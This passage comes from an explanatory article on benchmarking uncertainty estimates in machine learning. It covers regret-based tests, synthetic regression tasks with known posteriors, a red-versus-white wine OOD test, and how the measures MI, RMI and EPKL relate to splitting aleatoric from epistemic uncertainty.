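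On CIFAR-10H, the methods' ranking by regret had a rank correlation of only 0.18 with their ranking by detection of CIFAR100 images, and 0.04 with their ranking by detection of more distant OOD images. Across five datasets from other domains, such as microscopy and tree species, the median correlation was 0.21. The correlation was higher on photographs of faces with many guesses of each person's age, at 0.64 for similar OOD images and 0.47 for distant ones.

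Repeating the regret test with another random seed gave nearly the same ranking (0.93), so training noise alone does not explain the low values on CIFAR-10H. But with only 14 methods, a correlation of 0.18 is compatible with a true value anywhere between about −0.4 and 0.65. The correlations also depend on the loss function, and on CIFAR-10H they ranged from 0.22 to 0.53 under the Brier and zero-one losses.

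The regret test also covers only familiar images. Its results show that a method's success at OOD detection is a poor guide to how well it ranks familiar images by regret, but they do not show how well the method estimates regret on unfamiliar images. They also do not show whether MI, RMI or EPKL is best for a given set of samples, because Paplhám and colleagues compare whole methods, each with its own epistemic estimate.

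In active learning, choosing images for labelling by their true regret directly tests a perfect measure of epistemic uncertainty. On the datasets from other domains, this usually worked about as well as random selection or worse, and choosing by the entropy of the same network's prediction generally gave better images. A perfect measure can therefore do badly on a task that researchers use to judge measures of epistemic uncertainty.

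### Testing against a known truth

Wizgall and colleagues go further and construct regression tasks for which they can calculate the right answer. They take the inputs from 13 real datasets and replace the outcomes with artificial ones:

1. Choose a prior distribution over functions, based on Gaussian processes, decision trees or small neural networks.
2. Draw one function from it and add noise of a known size to produce the training outcomes.
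3. Update the same prior with these training data, which gives the correct posterior over functions.

The posterior is correct because the update uses the same prior that generated the function. There are 312 tasks, which include three kinds of prior, four patterns of noise and two ways of choosing training inputs. Wizgall and colleagues ran 17 methods on each task with ten random seeds.

They define epistemic uncertainty as the extra loss that the deployed prediction should expect if any function in the correct posterior may be true. For squared error, this has two parts:

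epistemic uncertainty = variance of the plausible truths + (deployed prediction − their mean)²

Suppose the plausible true values for an input are 4, 5 and 6, and the deployed model predicts 8. The variance of the plausible values is 0.67 and the squared gap between their mean and the prediction is 9, so the epistemic uncertainty is 9.67. If the prediction comes from an ensemble whose members predict 7.9, 8.0 and 8.1, the variance of their predictions gives an epistemic uncertainty of only 0.007, because the members share the same error.

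Using only the variance would ignore this error, but using only the deployed model's error against the one true function would miss the uncertainty that remains when the model is right by luck. If that function gives 5 and the model happens to predict 5, the error is zero, even though the training data do not rule out 4 or 6.

The methods' epistemic estimates had average rank correlations of 0.16 to 0.69 with the correct values, compared with 0.42 to 0.86 for their aleatoric estimates. The two best methods were a Gaussian process that also models the noise (VLGP) and a neural network with an approximate Gaussian process as its last layer (SNGP-Het). Every method tracked the variance of the plausible truths more closely than the full epistemic uncertainty, so the estimates largely missed the difference between the two. Paplhám and colleagues describe a similar finding from *Epistemic Uncertainty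 Estimation Methods Are Fundamentally Incomplete*, in which Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) retrained models on many datasets drawn from a known process. The usual estimates captured only part of the variance between the retrained models and none of their bias.

#### Red and white wine

Wizgall and colleagues compared these direct scores with an OOD test. They trained the methods on chemical measurements of white wine and used the epistemic estimates to detect red wine. Most red wines are far from the white ones, and distance alone from the training data gives an AUROC of 98%. The ranking of the methods by AUROC agreed well with their ranking on the 312 tasks (rank correlation 0.78).

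The agreement mostly disappeared when the comparison was limited to red and white wines at equal distances from the training data. The rank correlation fell to 0.28, and to about zero when the methods were judged by how well they tracked the variance alone. Deep ensembles now detected red wine best, with an AUROC of 66.6%, while VLGP reached only 53.4%.

For the tasks with a Gaussian-process prior, Wizgall and colleagues could also use the correct posterior variance as a detector. Its AUROC was 64.3%, compared with 95.4% for a classifier trained on labelled red and white wines, so a method can estimate the variance accurately and still detect little. Deep ensembles did as well as the correct variance on these tasks, at 64.5%, but ranked the inputs quite differently. After adjusting for distance, their estimates had a rank correlation of 0.37 with the correct variance, compared with 0.90 for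 VLGP. Matching the correct variance at detection therefore doesn't show that a method estimates it well. These results come from only one shift, with about 134 wines of each colour after matching, and Wizgall and colleagues describe it as an illustration.

### What regression can show about MI, RMI and EPKL

Most of these methods estimate epistemic uncertainty as the variance of the sampled models' predicted means. This variance is the squared-error version of MI, and under squared error all three measures rank inputs in the same order. The benchmark therefore compares ways of obtaining samples and cannot show which of the three measures works best in classification. It also cannot show the effect of near-zero class probabilities, which cause most of the large differences between the measures.

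The split itself does carry over. For classification under log loss, Wizgall and colleagues derive

epistemic uncertainty = MI of the plausible truths + KL(average of the plausible truths || deployed prediction)

Suppose the plausible true probabilities of "cat" for a blurred photograph are 30% and 70%, while every member of an ensemble predicts 95%. The MI of the plausible truths is 0.082, and the gap between their average and the ensemble's prediction is 0.830, for a total of 0.912. The ensemble's MI, RMI and EPKL are all zero.

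The gap resembles RMI, which also measures the divergence from an average to a model. But RMI uses the ensemble's own average, so it too misses errors that all the members share. Nobody has yet run the benchmark on classification, so we don't know how much these errors matter for image classifiers.

These formulas also suggest that entropy may detect OOD images well on CIFAR10 because it includes epistemic uncertainty that MI leaves out. If every photograph has exactly one right label, the true aleatoric uncertainty is zero and all uncertainty about the label is epistemic. For a learner with the correct posterior, the entropy of the average prediction then equals MI. CIFAR10 is close to this case, but real networks still give soft probabilities on such photographs. Expected entropy counts this softness as aleatoric, so MI leaves it out, although much of it may be epistemic.

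In the wine test, where the noise was real, adding the aleatoric estimate made most neural-network methods worse at detecting out-of-distribution inputs. For one Laplace method, the AUROC fell from 98.2% to 73.5%.

### Why a high correlation is not proof of failure

Mucsányi and colleagues computed expected entropy (meant to measure aleatoric uncertainty) and MI (meant to measure epistemic uncertainty) for 12 methods. The rank correlations between the two were 0.78 to 0.99 on ImageNet, and at least 0.88 for 11 of the 12 methods on CIFAR10. They concluded that the formulas fail to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. They accepted that some correlation is unavoidable, because ambiguous images are also rarer in the training data, but estimated that this explains a correlation of at most 0.45 on ImageNet.

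Later work weakened this conclusion. *Not Just How Much, But Where* describes a 2026 theorem that accurate estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty must be highly correlated when noisy inputs are also hard to learn. Paplhám and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between the true aleatoric uncertainty and the regret on CIFAR-10H, so a correlation of 0.88 between estimates on CIFAR10 is not surprising. A better test than correlation is whether each estimate stays the same when only the other kind of true uncertainty changes.

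In the regression tasks of Wizgall and colleagues, the true noise and the variance of the plausible truths had a correlation of 0.42. The aleatoric and epistemic estimates from deep ensembles had a correlation of 0.36, and those from one method based on boosted trees had a correlation of 1.00. The boosted-tree method computes its epistemic estimate by dividing its aleatoric estimate by a learned quantity, and this division evidently hardly changed the order of the inputs.

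The practical worry behind the original finding still remains. On two of the datasets that Paplhám and colleagues used, regret and total risk rank the images quite differently, so separate estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty could be useful. But for the median method, the best weighted sum of both estimates came only 4% closer to the optimum than the better estimate alone on one dataset, and 9% closer on the other.
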